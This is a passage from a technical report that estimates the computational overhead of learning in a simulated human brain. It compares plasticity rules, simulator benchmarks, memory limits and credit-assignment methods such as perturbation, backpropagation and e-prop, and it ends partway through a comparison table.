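The estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the Hebbian rule holds if the model does nothing at a synapse between spikes. If the model instead applies the same rule to every synapse every millisecond, it makes 1e17 updates per second and needs 5e17 FLOP/s.

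If the snapshot takes 1.4e15 FLOP/s, the learning overhead is about 1.7 when the model updates at spikes and about 360 when it updates every millisecond. This difference in timing changes the compute for the rule by a factor of 500, while using the 5 FLOP formula instead of the 3 FLOP one changes it by less than a factor of two.

That factor is the 1,000 steps in a second divided by two spikes, so it grows if neurons fire less often. At 0.1 spikes per second it would be 5,000. Simulators often use steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which would raise the larger total to 5e18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's best guess for learning is 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse, and he considers counting by time step instead one of the most plausible ways to reach a much higher figure.

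A simulation that runs in fixed time steps can't save much computation by taking longer steps. *Event-driven simulations of a plastic, spiking neural network* (2011) explains that spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) depends on precise spike times, so the model needs short steps even though the weights change slowly. The paper describes an event-driven method that instead calculates when the next event will happen and jumps straight to it. Ten times the precision takes ten times the computation with fixed steps, but the time the event-driven method needs to locate a spike grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

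In *Distributed simulation of polychronous and plastic spiking neural networks* (2013), the measured running time of a simulator with STDP was proportional to the number of synapses, the firing rate and the length of time simulated. This is consistent with counting the computation per spike, because the firing rate would have made little difference if the program had spent most of its time updating every synapse at every step.

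### When a synapse can wait

A model does not need to update a synapse's weight between spikes, because the weight has no effect until the next spike arrives. The model can update the weight then, provided that the change since the last update can still be calculated.

A program can easily skip the intermediate time steps when the rule has a closed-form solution, a formula that gives the result after any length of time in one calculation. For example, a trace with a decay time of 20 milliseconds loses about 5% of its value every millisecond. To find its value after 200 milliseconds, a program could multiply by 0.951 two hundred times or by e^(−10) once, and the results would be the same apart from rounding.

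Three-factor rules look harder to postpone, because dopamine levels may change at any moment and every change affects every synapse that has an eligibility trace. But between updates the trace decays along a known curve, and all the synapses in a region receive the same dopamine signal. The model can therefore keep one running total for the region, adding to it at every time step *t*:

G(new) = G + M × e^(−t/τE) × length of step

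Here *M* is the dopamine signal at that step. When a synapse next needs its weight, having last been updated at time *t₀*, the whole change it has missed is

E(t₀) × e^(t₀/τE) × (G now − G at t₀)

This is exact, apart from errors due to the length of the step. The running total takes almost no compute, since there is only one per region. Bringing the weight up to date takes about 4 FLOP if the program looks up the factor e^(t₀/τE), which many synapses share. Decaying the eligibility trace takes about 13 FLOP, and calculating the STDP change and adding it takes another 14, for a total of 31.

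| Rule and timing | FLOP per update | FLOP/s for the reference brain | Learning overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian, at each spike | 5 | 1e15 | 1.7 |
| STDP, at each spike | 14 | 2.8e15 | 3.0 |
| Three-factor, at each spike | 31 | 6.2e15 | 5.4 |
| Hebbian, every millisecond | 5 | 5e17 | about 360 |

These are hand counts of simple formulas, and a careful programmer could lower most of them. The first three rules need 10, 28 and 62 FLOP per spike through a synapse, all within Carlsmith's range for learning.

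Some rules don't allow this shortcut. Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck*, mention the receiving neuron's membrane voltage as another possible third factor. Thousands of other synapses raise and lower that voltage, so no formula can predict it from the state of a single synapse. A program could record the voltage and update each synapse from the recording later, but that only postpones the arithmetic. The shortcut also fails if several chemicals inside a synapse interact in a way that has no closed-form solution.

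If the brain's rule depends on such a signal from moment to moment, the count by millisecond is more accurate. An approximation might still avoid most of the operations, for instance by using the voltage only around the time of a spike. Whether learning would still work with that approximation depends on facts about the brain that can't be found by counting operations.

A model can also calculate contributions to a weight change at one rate and apply them at another. *Scaling of a large-scale simulation of synchronous slow-wave and asynchronous awake-like activity* (Pastorelli, Capone and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulator that can calculate an STDP contribution at every relevant spike, add it to a slowly fading total at the synapse, and use that total to change the weight once per second. At that rate, a simulation of the reference brain would need only 1e14 weight updates per second,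 but it would still have to calculate the contributions at each spike.

### What simulators gain by waiting

In *Even Faster SNN Simulation with Lazy+Event-driven Plasticity and Shared Atomics*, Bautembach, Oikonomidis and Argyros (2021) measured how much time these shortcuts save on a graphics processor. They started with the naive method, which updates every changeable synapse at every step, 10,000 times per simulated second. Their test network had STDP at 40% of its synapses, each of which used 12 bytes of memory.

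The naive method fails because of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can move data to and from its memory. To run a network of a billion synapses in real time, the processor would have to read and write 400 million plastic synapses 10,000 times per second, which comes to 96 terabytes per second. The V100 GPU used in the study can move about 0.7 terabytes per second.

The first improvement was to leave a synapse untouched until its sending neuron fired. The program then loaded the synapse once, worked through all the steps the synapse had missed, and stored the result. This "lazy" method does the same number of calculations as the naive one, but it ran 5 times faster because it moved less data.

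To update a synapse for the time steps it missed, a simulator needs the times when the receiving neuron fired. Some simulators keep a second list of connections, sorted by receiving neuron, which doubles the memory needed to store the connections. Bautembach and colleagues instead gave each neuron a 64-bit number in which each bit records whether the neuron fired at one recent time step. The simulator reads this number when it updates the synapse. Because this record covers only 64 steps, or 6.4 milliseconds, the simulator has to update most synapses when the record is full, before the sending neuron fires again.

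The second improvement was to jump from one recorded spike to the next and use the closed-form solution for the time between. This made the program another 6 times faster, or 30 times faster than the naive method. When the researchers removed the spike checks and updated each synapse in a single step, they gained only another 25%, so there was little left to save with this design. For a rule without a closed-form solution, their simulator goes back to working through every step.

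Both speedups compare ways of running the same plastic network, so neither measures learning overhead. However, they do undermine 5e17 FLOP/s as an estimate for simple rules. As far as Bautembach and colleagues know, nobody uses the naive method, because it is too slow.

*Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, an older review of simulation software, compares the speed of one network with and without STDP. On eight processors, the network ran 6.5 times slower than real time with fixed synapses and 14 times slower with STDP at the synapses between excitatory neurons, so STDP increased the running time by a factor of about 2.2. The factor would presumably have been higher if all the synapses had been able to change, and part of the increase could come from changes in firing as the weights shifted. At the slower speed, the juggler's thirty hours of practice would take about two and a half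 weeks to simulate, even though this network was tiny compared with a brain.

Running time is only a rough guide to how much arithmetic a simulation does. In *Continuous benchmarking*, Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues (2026) tried to speed up STDP in NEST, a widely used simulator, by replacing the exponential with a table of precomputed values. NEST places spikes on a grid of time steps, typically 0.1 milliseconds apart, so only a limited number of time differences can occur. The table works only if all the synapses share the same decay times.

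In the hand count above, the exponential accounts for 10 of the 14 FLOP in an STDP update. But the lookup table shortened the time NEST spent delivering spikes, which includes the plasticity updates, by only about 5% on average. Looking up a value also takes time, and the delivery phase includes a lot of work besides the exponential. An earlier reorganisation of how NEST exchanges and delivers spikes cut delivery time by 45% on the same benchmark without simplifying the model.

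Timings from different laboratories are also hard to compare. Vogelsang and colleagues report that researchers working remotely during the pandemic got significantly different results from supposedly identical specifications, and sometimes took months to find the tiny differences responsible. A ratio such as 14 to 6.5, measured with the same network on the same number of processors, is more trustworthy than one obtained by comparing one team's plastic network with another's fixed one.

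### Memory and the traffic to it

An ordinary computer simulating a brain spends a lot of time waiting for data. When a neuron fires, the program has to find thousands of receiving neurons whose records are scattered through memory. Pronold and colleagues describe this memory access as practically random, which makes the processor's small, fast caches ineffective. They cut simulation time by up to half by rearranging the code so that the processor could fetch data before it was needed. The synapses in their simulations were fixed, so these delays occur even without learning.

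*Multi-GPU SNN Simulation with Static Load Balancing* (2021), also by Bautembach's group, shows that learning can change what limits a simulation's speed. When the researchers moved from a 2080 Ti graphics card to a V100, which is about 25% faster, their two networks with fixed synapses ran no faster. Atomic operations, which stop several processor threads from changing the same number at once, limited those networks. Memory bandwidth limited the version with plastic synapses, which ran about 20% faster on the V100.

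On V100s, the $10,000 processors in Carlsmith's comparison, the memory traffic would take far more processors than the arithmetic. At 1e14 FLOP/s each, ten V100s could do the Hebbian arithmetic for the reference brain. If each synapse takes up 12 bytes, and the program reads and writes it once for every arriving spike, handling the receiving neuron's spikes in the same pass, the memory traffic is 2.4e15 bytes per second. That would take about 3,400 V100s. With the naive method and one-millisecond steps, the arithmetic would take 5,000 V100s and the memory traffic about 3.4 million.

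Plasticity also increases the memory each synapse needs. In the simulator of Pastorelli and colleagues, a fixed synapse takes up 12 bytes: four each to identify the sending and receiving neurons, two for the weight, one for the delay and one for the type of synapse. Plasticity adds four bytes for the time of the last spike and four for the accumulated change. The reference brain would therefore need 1,200 terabytes without plasticity and 2,000 with it. Adding a four-byte eligibility trace to each synapse would bring the total to 2,400 terabytes.

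The V100 GPUs in Bautembach's tests had 16 gigabytes of memory each, so storing the fixed synapses would take 75,000 of them and storing the plastic ones 125,000. The arithmetic for the snapshot and the Hebbian rule together would take only 24. Learning increases the memory needed modestly, to 1.7 to 2 times that of the snapshot, but even the snapshot needs far more GPUs for storage than for arithmetic.

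Local rules worsen the memory shortage that Zanichelli and colleagues identified, but they add little traffic to the connections between processors, the other main limit. Simulators such as NEST store a neuron's incoming synapses alongside the neuron, so the machine that updates a weight already has the arriving spike and the receiving neuron's spikes. A three-factor rule adds only messages carrying the dopamine level.

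Izhikevich saved memory by regenerating the connections from a formula instead of storing them, and the simulator GeNN offers this as an option. Learning also rules out this method. A weight that has changed with experience depends on what has happened at that synapse, so the program has to store it because the original formula can't regenerate it.

### The largest simulations

Supercomputers can run networks with tens of billions of synapses, usually with learning switched off. Pastorelli and colleagues simulated a sheet of model cortex with 46 million neurons and more than 70 billion synapses on up to 1,024 processor cores. Their simulator can model STDP, but they turned it off for these tests. It handled 2.3 to 4.1 billion synaptic events per second, counting each arriving spike as one event. If every synapse received one spike per second, the network would run roughly 17 to 30 times slower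 than real time. Simulating the reference brain in real time would require handling at least 24,000 times as many events per second.

Pronold and colleagues simulated 125,000 neurons per process, or 64 million across 512 processes, again with fixed synapses. Beyond that size, delivering spikes took less than half the running time because communication between the machines took longer.

Vogelsang and colleagues did include STDP when they tested their table of exponentials in 2026. They simulated 90,000 neurons and a billion synapses on each node of a supercomputer, using up to 64 nodes, so the largest network had about 5.8 million neurons and 64 billion synapses. The reference brain has about 1,600 times as many synapses and would need 100,000 nodes at the same number of synapses per node. Each run covered ten seconds of simulated time, which is enough to measure the speed of the updates but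 only long enough for the juggler to make a few throws.

Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle for small brains. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a single graphics processor can now simulate an entire nervous system the size of an insect's. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues has roughly 50 million synapses, which would take up only one gigabyte at 20 bytes each, including the extra data for plasticity.

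Zanichelli and colleagues report that feasibility studies on large clusters of graphics processors have approached the scale of the human brain, with simplified biophysics. The number of neurons in such a simulation is a poor guide to its capacity to learn, because a program that regenerates its synapses can simulate a larger network than it could if it had to store the changes that learning made to each one.

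Three-factor rules also require data on neuromodulation that more hardware can't supply. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most brain models still leave out neuromodulation, and that measurements of neuromodulators across the brain remain sparse. A modeler can give every synapse an eligibility trace using about 31 FLOP per update, but still has to decide when simulated dopamine arrives and how much to release.

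## How cost grows with the method of credit assignment

Methods of credit assignment differ in how they identify the synapses that caused a mistake, and some need far more compute than others. After a single mistake, such as a dropped ball, a three-factor rule with one dopamine signal doesn't distinguish the synapses that caused it from the others that were active at the time.

Richards distinguished at least three types of learning algorithm by how the compute they need grows with network size, according to Open Philanthropy's interview notes. Perturbation methods make random changes and keep those that bring reward. First-order methods, such as backpropagation, calculate how steeply the error rises or falls with each weight. Second-order methods also calculate how that steepness changes.

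The compute needed to learn a skill is the compute for one learning step multiplied by the number of steps. Learning overhead measures only the compute per step, so a method with a low overhead can still use a lot of compute if it needs many steps.

A chain of three neurons, A, B and C, can illustrate most of the methods. After A, each neuron's activity is the previous neuron's activity multiplied by the weight between them. A's activity is 2, the weight from A to B is 0.5 and the weight from B to C is 0.6, so B's activity is 1 and C's is 0.6. The task requires C's activity to be 1, and the error, half the squared difference, is 0.08. The learner has to discover that raising either weight would reduce the error.

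### Trying changes at random

Weight perturbation shifts every weight by a small random amount and checks whether the error falls. The rule is

change in w = −η × (E′ − E) / σ² × ψ

where *ψ* is the random shift of that weight, *σ* is the typical size of the shifts, *E* and *E′* are the errors without and with them, and *η* sets the speed of learning. If the error falls, each weight moves further in the direction of its shift. If the error rises, each weight moves the other way.

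Suppose both weights in the chain shift up by 0.01. The error falls by 0.0086, so the formula gives each weight an upward push of 0.86 before multiplying by *η*. In a second trial, the first weight shifts up by 0.01 and the second down by 0.01. The error still falls, by 0.0007, so the formula gives the second weight a downward push of 0.07, which is the wrong direction. Over the two trials, the pushes average 0.47 and 0.40, close to the correct values of 0.48 and 0.40, so two trials are enough for this small network.

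Node perturbation adds noise to each neuron's activity rather than to each synaptic weight, and calculates the weight changes from the neuron's inputs. For the reference brain, this takes 1e11 random numbers per trial instead of 1e14.

Both methods need little compute per trial. Suppose the reference brain receives one reward signal per second and keeps its random shifts constant for that second. For node perturbation, each synapse counts its arriving spikes, at 1 FLOP per spike, then multiplies the count by a number from the receiving neuron and adds the result to its weight. That takes 3e14 FLOP/s. Weight perturbation takes about the same if each shift is up or down by a fixed amount. Adding either to the snapshot's 1.4e15 FLOP/s gives a learning overhead of about 1.2, which agrees with Carlsmith's estimate of less than 2 for node perturbation.

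This count assumes that the learner compares each reward with the average of recent rewards. Unlike the juggler, who can't make the same throw twice, computer experiments usually run the network twice on the same input, with and without the noise, which at least doubles the compute.

### Why large networks need more trials

Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated how fast these methods can learn in a simple case. Their network has one layer of weights, connecting *N* inputs to *M* outputs, and must learn to copy another network of the same kind. Each method has a highest usable learning speed, above which the error grows instead of shrinking. Near the best speed, each example multiplies the remaining error by roughly

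gradient descent: 1 − 1/N

node perturbation: 1 − 1/(M × N)

weight perturbation: 1 − 1/(M × N²)

Gradient descent here uses the exact slope for each example. With 20 inputs and 25 outputs, the size Werfel and colleagues simulated, these formulas imply that cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 90 examples with gradient descent, 2,300 with node perturbation and 46,000 with weight perturbation. The perturbation methods also never reach zero error, because the random shifts continue.

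The slowdown comes from noise. A single trial produces one number, the change in error, which reflects all the random shifts at once. For any one weight, the effects of the other shifts are noise that only averaging over trials can remove. Werfel and colleagues found that the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of independent shifts, although earlier work had suggested that it grew only with the square root. Shifting one weight at a time doesn't help, because the weights must then be tested one after another.

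Given this result, perturbation seems far too slow for a brain to learn by. The reference brain has 1e11 neurons to perturb, and a person who receives one reward signal per second has received about 1e9 by age thirty. If node perturbation needs 1e11 trials to estimate the slope that gradient descent gets from one example, a single step would take about 3,200 years. After thirty years, the estimate would still contain ten times as much noise as signal. Weight perturbation, which shifts 1e14 weights, would need 3.2 million years.

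The calculation extends a result for one layer of linear neurons to an entire brain, and it treats all 1e11 neurons as a single unit with a single reward. Feedback may be much richer. The juggler sees how far each ball missed her hand and feels when she let go, and perhaps only the circuits involved in throwing need to respond. If the brain had 100,000 modules of a million neurons, each with its own feedback ten times per second, a module could collect a million trials in just over a day and estimate the slope about 10,000 times in thirty years. But the brain would still have to turn a missed catch into the right signal for each module, which is part of the credit assignment problem.

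Werfel and colleagues also describe their case as a kind of worst case, because every input direction matters equally. Perturbation can do better when a problem effectively has fewer dimensions. In the journal version, *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks* (2005), they say that node perturbation can perform about as well as gradient descent when there are few outputs, and that their conclusions depend on the learning problem.

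Some of the best evidence against the pessimistic calculation comes from Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*. They trained networks with nine layers of adjustable weights to recognise ten kinds of clothing in small pictures, and varied the networks' size by changing the width of the layers. They measured how many trials the networks needed to estimate the slope accurately and, separately, how many they needed to recognise 80% of new pictures correctly.

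As theory predicts, the number of trials needed to estimate the slope accurately grew in proportion to the number of weights for weight perturbation, and to the square root of that number for node perturbation. But the number of trials needed to reach 80% accuracy varied less than tenfold across networks whose sizes varied more than a thousandfold. Node perturbation reached that accuracy only about twice as fast as weight perturbation. On one of the networks, both methods matched backpropagation's accuracy of 91.6%, though after many more steps.

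Oripov and colleagues changed the weights after every trial, so each change relied on a very poor estimate of the slope. Averaging over more trials before each change reduced the number of changes by several orders of magnitude, but changing the weights immediately was fastest overall. A wide network may also need little training in its inner layers, which would explain why extra weights did so little harm.

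Training did take much longer when the task was harder, with more kinds of clothing to distinguish. If the number of trials depends more on difficulty than on size, the brain's 1e11 neurons are less of an obstacle than they appear, but people learn tasks far harder than recognising ten kinds of clothing. Oripov and colleagues also had electronic hardware in mind. At a million trials per second, such hardware would complete a billion in about 16 minutes, while a person who gets one reward per second would need about thirty years.

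*Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) shows how much experience the last few percentage points of accuracy can take. The task is to recognise handwritten digits, and the smallest network has 100 neurons between its inputs and outputs. After ten passes through the 60,000 training images, weight perturbation reached 90.2% accuracy and backpropagation 97.4%. In a longer run, weight perturbation reached about 96.8% after some 450,000 weight changes, each based on 4,000 images.

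That run used 1.8 billion image presentations, which would take 57 years at one per second, while ten passes with backpropagation would take a week. When the network changed its weights after each image, which is closer to how an animal has to learn, weight perturbation reached about 63% accuracy after 50,000 changes and backpropagation about 95%. Networks with five inner layers were harder to train, and one improved for a while and then collapsed. The experiments come from Inoue's 2023 master's thesis, and he read some of the accuracies off graphs.

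Better versions of perturbation could narrow the gap with backpropagation. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) cites earlier work in which node perturbation needed 100 to 1,000 times as many training cycles as backpropagation, and proposes variants that learn orders of magnitude faster than the original and in some settings rival backpropagation. One of these variants needs about as many FLOP per step as backpropagation, while the original needs fewer.

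If a perturbation learner needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person gets in thirty years, it would use 1.7e27 FLOP at 1.7e15 FLOP/s. A backpropagation learner that needed only the thirty years would use 4.2e24 FLOP at 4.2e15 FLOP/s, about 400 times less in total, even though it uses more compute per second. An emulation that has to keep pace with a living person can't get the extra experience.

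### Passing the error backwards

Backpropagation calculates the slope of the error with respect to every weight from a single example. It runs the network forwards, finds the error at the output, and works backwards through the connections.

In the three-neuron chain, C is at 0.6 and should be at 1, so its error signal is −0.4. The slope for the weight from B to C is this signal multiplied by B's activity, −0.4 × 1 = −0.4. To measure B's contribution, the method multiplies C's error signal by the weight from B to C, which gives B an error signal of −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24. The slope for the weight from A to B is B's error signal multiplied by A's activity, −0.24 × 2 = −0.48. Both slopes are negative, so both weights should rise.

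With *η* at 0.1, the weights become 0.548 and 0.64. C's activity rises to about 0.70, and the error falls from 0.08 to 0.045 in one step. When neurons respond non-linearly, the method also multiplies each neuron's error signal by the slope of its response.

Backpropagation doesn't rely on trying alternatives, so a larger network needs more arithmetic per step but avoids the noise that grows with network size in perturbation methods. Each weight is used once to pass activity forwards, once to pass errors back and once to calculate its own slope. As Richards put it, the compute grows linearly with the number of neurons and synapses, and learning adds only a small constant factor.

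### Why some people count two passes and others three

Carlsmith estimates that first-order methods take about twice the compute of a static network in total, reasoning that the backward pass takes roughly as much as the forward pass. People who train artificial networks usually count the total as three forward passes instead. The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes 4 FLOP per weight, because one multiplication and one addition carry the error to the earlier neuron, and another pair adds the weight's slope to a running total. The total is 6 FLOP per weight, or three forward passes.

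The figure of 2 is right if the count includes only sending the error signals back through the network. The figure of 3 also includes computing the slopes, but usually leaves out the final change to each weight, because training typically makes one change for thousands or millions of examples. A learner that changes its weights after every example needs another multiplication and subtraction for each weight, which brings the total to 8 FLOP, or four forward passes.

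Pearlmutter's best guess for the overhead was also 2, according to Open Philanthropy's notes of his interview. He said it could be more or less, but called it a number that people actually understand. The learning algorithms that are known to work in large systems, and that people have worked to optimise, have roughly that overhead. He also mentioned a colleague's work on automatic differentiation, which calculates the derivatives of almost any program with an overhead of at most 6.

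A single operation shows why the limit is about that size. If a program multiplies two changing numbers, working backwards takes two more multiplications, one for each number, and usually two additions to combine the results with other influences, so one operation becomes five. This ratio holds however long the program is, so it doesn't grow with the size of the network.

Pearlmutter's argument is persuasive for a model that only has to meet the human-level standard, because that model can use any method that works. It is weaker for an emulation of an individual, because the efficiency of engineered methods is only indirect evidence about which method a particular brain uses. A brain might also use a method that needs more arithmetic but less experience.

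Experts who agree on backpropagation don't always estimate the same overhead. Richards favoured a method whose compute grows similarly, but thought it reasonable to allow about ten times as much compute for learning as for transmission, counted as roughly 1 FLOP per spike through a synapse. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone expected both backpropagation-like methods and three-factor rules to take within one or two orders of magnitude of 1 FLOP per spike. The upper end would be 1e16 FLOP/s for the reference brain, an overhead of about 8 on top of a snapshot with Izhikevich neurons.

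### When errors are denser than spikes

The small factors for backpropagation all assume that the backward pass is about as sparse as the forward pass. Artificial networks meet this assumption almost automatically because they generally use every weight in both passes. But in the reference brain, only about 1 in 1,000 synapses receives a spike in any given millisecond, and the snapshot skips the rest.

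Error signals may be less sparse than spikes. A neuron that stayed silent can still have contributed to a mistake, because firing might have prevented it. If the model passes an error back through every synapse every millisecond, at 2 FLOP each, it needs 2e17 FLOP/s. This raises the overhead from a factor of 2 or 3 to about 140.

Sending errors less often would avoid most of this. If errors are sent ten times per second, the same calculation takes 2e15 FLOP/s, and the overhead is about 2.4. Sending errors as spikes would also save compute, because only neurons with an error to correct would send anything. It is uncertain how coarse the errors can be before learning suffers, and the answer affects the result much more than whether one counts two passes or three.

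### Using curvature

The slope shows which way to change a weight but not how far. Suppose the error surface is a long, narrow valley, with a curvature of 100 across it and 1 along it. Gradient descent has to take small steps to avoid overshooting across the valley. With *η* at 0.01, it reaches the valley floor in one step, but each further step covers only 1% of the remaining distance along the valley. Covering 99% of the distance to the lowest point takes about 460 steps. A second-order method divides each slope by the curvature in that direction and, in this idealised valley, reaches the lowest point in one step.

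With more than a few weights, the best change in one weight depends on how the others change. A complete description of the curvature therefore needs a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. For 1e14 weights that is 1e28 entries, or 4e28 bytes at four bytes each, more than ten trillion times the memory that the synapses need. Using the matrix to find the best step requires on the order of the cube of the number of weights, or 1e42 operations, which would take the Fugaku supercomputer several million times the age of the universe.

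Richards said that second-order methods are arguably much better than first-order ones, but that people avoid them because the compute per step grows polynomially with network size. This is a fair description of methods that use the full curvature matrix, but it is too strong if it covers every method that uses curvature.

A learner can get useful information from the matrix without computing all of it. To find the curvature in one direction, it shifts the weights slightly in that direction and recalculates the slopes. In the three-neuron chain, raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the two slopes from −0.48 and −0.40 to about −0.4656 and −0.3958. Dividing the differences by 0.01 gives 1.44 and 0.42, approximately the matrix's entries for that weight. This operation is called a Hessian-vector product, and it takes about one extra backpropagation step, however large the network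 is.

A method that used ten such products for each weight change would need about 33 forward passes, three for the original slopes and thirty for the products. For the reference brain, that is 4.6e16 FLOP/s. The method would be worth using if it cut the number of steps more than elevenfold compared with backpropagation. But curvature calculated from one example can be misleading, and averaging over many examples adds to the compute.

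Other approximations keep a much smaller table, and the simplest store one or two extra numbers per weight. Adam, a standard method in machine learning, keeps running averages of each weight's slope and squared slope, and takes smaller steps for weights with large slopes. When Oripov and colleagues combined Adam with weight perturbation, averaging 1,000 trials for each change, they needed 37% fewer weight changes to reach 80% accuracy.

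Shampoo and Muon, which some developers used to train large models in 2025 and 2026, treat the weights between two layers as a matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have 1e12 entries. Shampoo instead uses past slopes to estimate two tables with a million entries each, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. Muon averages recent slopes and rescales the result so that no single direction dominates. It's debatable whether Muon belongs in this class, because it doesn't measure curvature directly.

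Muon's extra arithmetic can be tiny. Rescaling an *n* by *n* matrix with five rounds of three matrix multiplications takes about 30 × n³ FLOP, while backpropagation through it takes 6 × n² FLOP per example. With *n* at 10,000 and one weight change for every ten million examples, the rescaling adds 0.5% to the compute for backpropagation. If the learner changed its weights after every example, the rescaling would take 50,000 times as much compute as backpropagation. Large AI models can use such methods because they spread the compute for each weight change over an enormous number of examples, but a person who has to learn from the morning's mistakes by the afternoon has far fewer examples to spread it over.

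None of this shows that the brain uses curvature. Marblestone had seen no proposal for how it could, and Carlsmith had not heard anyone argue that it does.

### Learning from what happened earlier

The three-neuron chain has no memory, but the juggler's brain contains loops, so a neuron's activity can affect the same neuron a little later. A bad throw may begin with a shift in posture two seconds before the ball falls. To assign credit for the throw, the learner has to connect the error with earlier activity.

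Backpropagation through time treats each moment as another layer. The program records the whole network's activity, then works backwards from the latest moment to the earliest when the error arrives. This still takes about as much compute as three forward passes if the errors are as sparse as the spikes, but storing the records requires extra memory. At one four-byte number per neuron per millisecond, the reference brain would produce 400 terabytes of records per second. After five seconds, the records would take up as much space as the plastic synapses.

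A program can save memory by recording only occasional moments and replaying the stretches between them as needed. For an hour of juggling practice, it could save about 1,900 evenly spaced moments. These and the stretch being replayed would take up about 1,500 terabytes, instead of 1.4 million. The replay adds one forward pass, bringing the total computation to the equivalent of about four forward passes. However, the juggler would learn nothing from her first throw until the hour was over.

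Real-time recurrent learning works forwards instead, so it can change the weights at any moment. For each pair of a neuron and a weight, it stores a number that measures how much a small change in that weight would have altered the neuron's current activity. A fully connected network of 100 neurons needs a million of these numbers, and each time step takes about 1e8 multiplications. The reference brain would need 1e25 numbers. Each time step would carry the effect of each of 1e14 weights through all 1e14 synapses, so a second of activity would take about 2e31 FLOP.

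E-prop, a method developed for networks of spiking neurons, drops most of these numbers. For each synapse, it keeps only the effect on the receiving neuron and ignores effects that return later through other neurons. Each synapse has an eligibility trace, as in a three-factor rule, but each neuron gets its own error signal instead of the shared dopamine signal. The traces take up only 400 terabytes, and the method can learn while the juggler is still practising.

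The compute for e-prop depends on how often its traces need updating. If they need updating only when spikes occur, the arithmetic is probably close to the 6.2e15 FLOP/s of the three-factor rule. But e-prop's traces usually depend on the receiving neuron's voltage, so they have to be updated between spikes too. Updating every trace every millisecond, at 5 FLOP per update, would take 5e17 FLOP/s. Delivering the error signals adds to either figure.

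The methods trade off memory, compute and accuracy. Backpropagation through time gives the exact slopes with little extra arithmetic, but it has to store the network's past activity. Real-time recurrent learning gives the exact slopes without storing that history, but it needs an infeasible amount of memory and arithmetic. E-prop is feasible because it only approximates the slopes. If the juggler's shift in posture affected her throw through a long series of other neurons, e-prop might underestimate that effect.

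### Networks that settle before they learn

Some methods avoid a separate backward pass by spreading the error through the network's own activity. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and neurons adjust their activity until the total prediction error is as small as possible. The weights change only after this adjustment, based on information available at each synapse.

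In the three-neuron chain, suppose the learner holds C at its correct value of 1. B starts at 1, which is what A predicts, but B then predicts 0.6 for C. Raising B improves its prediction of C and worsens A's prediction of B. The best compromise sets B to about 1.18, which leaves errors of 0.18 at B and 0.29 at C. Multiplying each error by the sending neuron's activity gives an upward push of 0.35 for both weights. Backpropagation gave 0.48 and 0.40, so the two methods agree on the direction of the changes but not their size.

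B takes time to settle. If it moves by a fifth of the local slope at each step, it needs about 15 steps to cover 99% of the distance to its settled value. In equilibrium propagation, the network also has to settle, twice for each example: first freely, then with its output nudged slightly towards the correct answer. The weight changes depend on how the activity at the two ends of each synapse differs between the two settled states.

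On an ordinary computer, the number of settling steps multiplies the compute. If a network could produce its answer in one forward pass but needs 100 steps to settle, learning takes about 100 times as much compute as running it. For the reference brain, learning would then take 1.4e17 FLOP/s.

A brain model might avoid this multiplication, because it already runs through 1,000 steps per second. If the network settles during its ordinary activity, 100 steps take a tenth of a second and need no additional passes. The main drawback is then delay, since the network can learn only about ten times per second. At 5 FLOP per synapse per update, learning would add 5e15 FLOP/s, an overhead of 4.6. The method would work only if the outside world stayed fairly still while the network settled, but a falling ball can move a long way in a tenth of a second.

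### The methods compared

Each total in the table combines the learning method with a snapshot that needs 1.4e15 FLOP/s. The figures are rough estimates for one second of activity in the reference brain. They exclude the compute for any additional experience a method might need, so the methods at the top of the table would not necessarily learn to juggle with the least compute.

| Method | Total FLOP/s | Learning overhead | Further cost or condition |
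|---|---|---|---|
| Node or weight perturbation, one reward per second | 1.7e15 | 1.2 | In the worst case, 1e11 (node) or 1e14 (weight) times as many steps as gradient descent |
| Backpropagation | 2.8e15 to 4.2e15 | 2 to 3 | Errors as sparse as spikes |
| Backpropagation through time, with replay | 5.6e15 | 4 | About 1,500 terabytes for an hour of activity |
| Settling during ordinary activity | 6.4e15 | 4.6 | About ten weight changes per second |
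| Three-factor rule, at each spike | 7.6e15 | 5.4 | 400 terabytes of traces, and the same reward signal for a whole region |
| E-prop | 7.6e15 to 5e17 | 5.4 to 360 | 400 terabytes of traces, and approximate slopes |
| Backpropagation with ten curvature products | 4.6e16 | 33 | Needs reliable estimates of curvature |
| Settling with 100 extra passes | 1.4e17 | about 100 | None beyond the repeated passes |
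| Backpropagation, errors at every synapse every millisecond | 2e17 | about 140 | A separate error signal for every neuron |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 2e31 | 1.4e16 | 4e13 terabytes |
| Full curvature matrix, once per second | 1e42 | 7e26 | 4e16 terabytes |

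## What experiments show about the brain's learning method

The overheads in the table range from 1.2 to 7e26. Real-time recurrent learning and the full curvature matrix have the two highest, and both can be ruled out without experiments because they need far more memory than a brain could hold. The other methods could plausibly fit inside a brain, and to distinguish between them, researchers have to observe neurons and synapses while an animal learns.

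### What each method predicts

Suppose one neuron in the juggler's brain makes her throws lower and a neighbouring neuron makes them higher. After a throw that is too low, a method with a single reward signal sends the same signal to both. Backpropagation sends opposite signals, which push the first neuron's activity down and the second's up. With enough practice the two methods can produce the same result, so an experimenter who sees only that the first neuron has become quieter can't tell which method caused it. The signals that reach the neurons during learning are better evidence.

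Timing can also help distinguish between learning rules. STDP links spikes that are tens of milliseconds apart, while a rule with eligibility traces can link events that are seconds apart. If the brain uses predictive coding, activity should shift before synapses change, as in the three-neuron chain, where B's activity moved from 1 to 1.18 before either weight changed.

| Method | Signal that guides the change | Evidence against it |
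|---|---|---|
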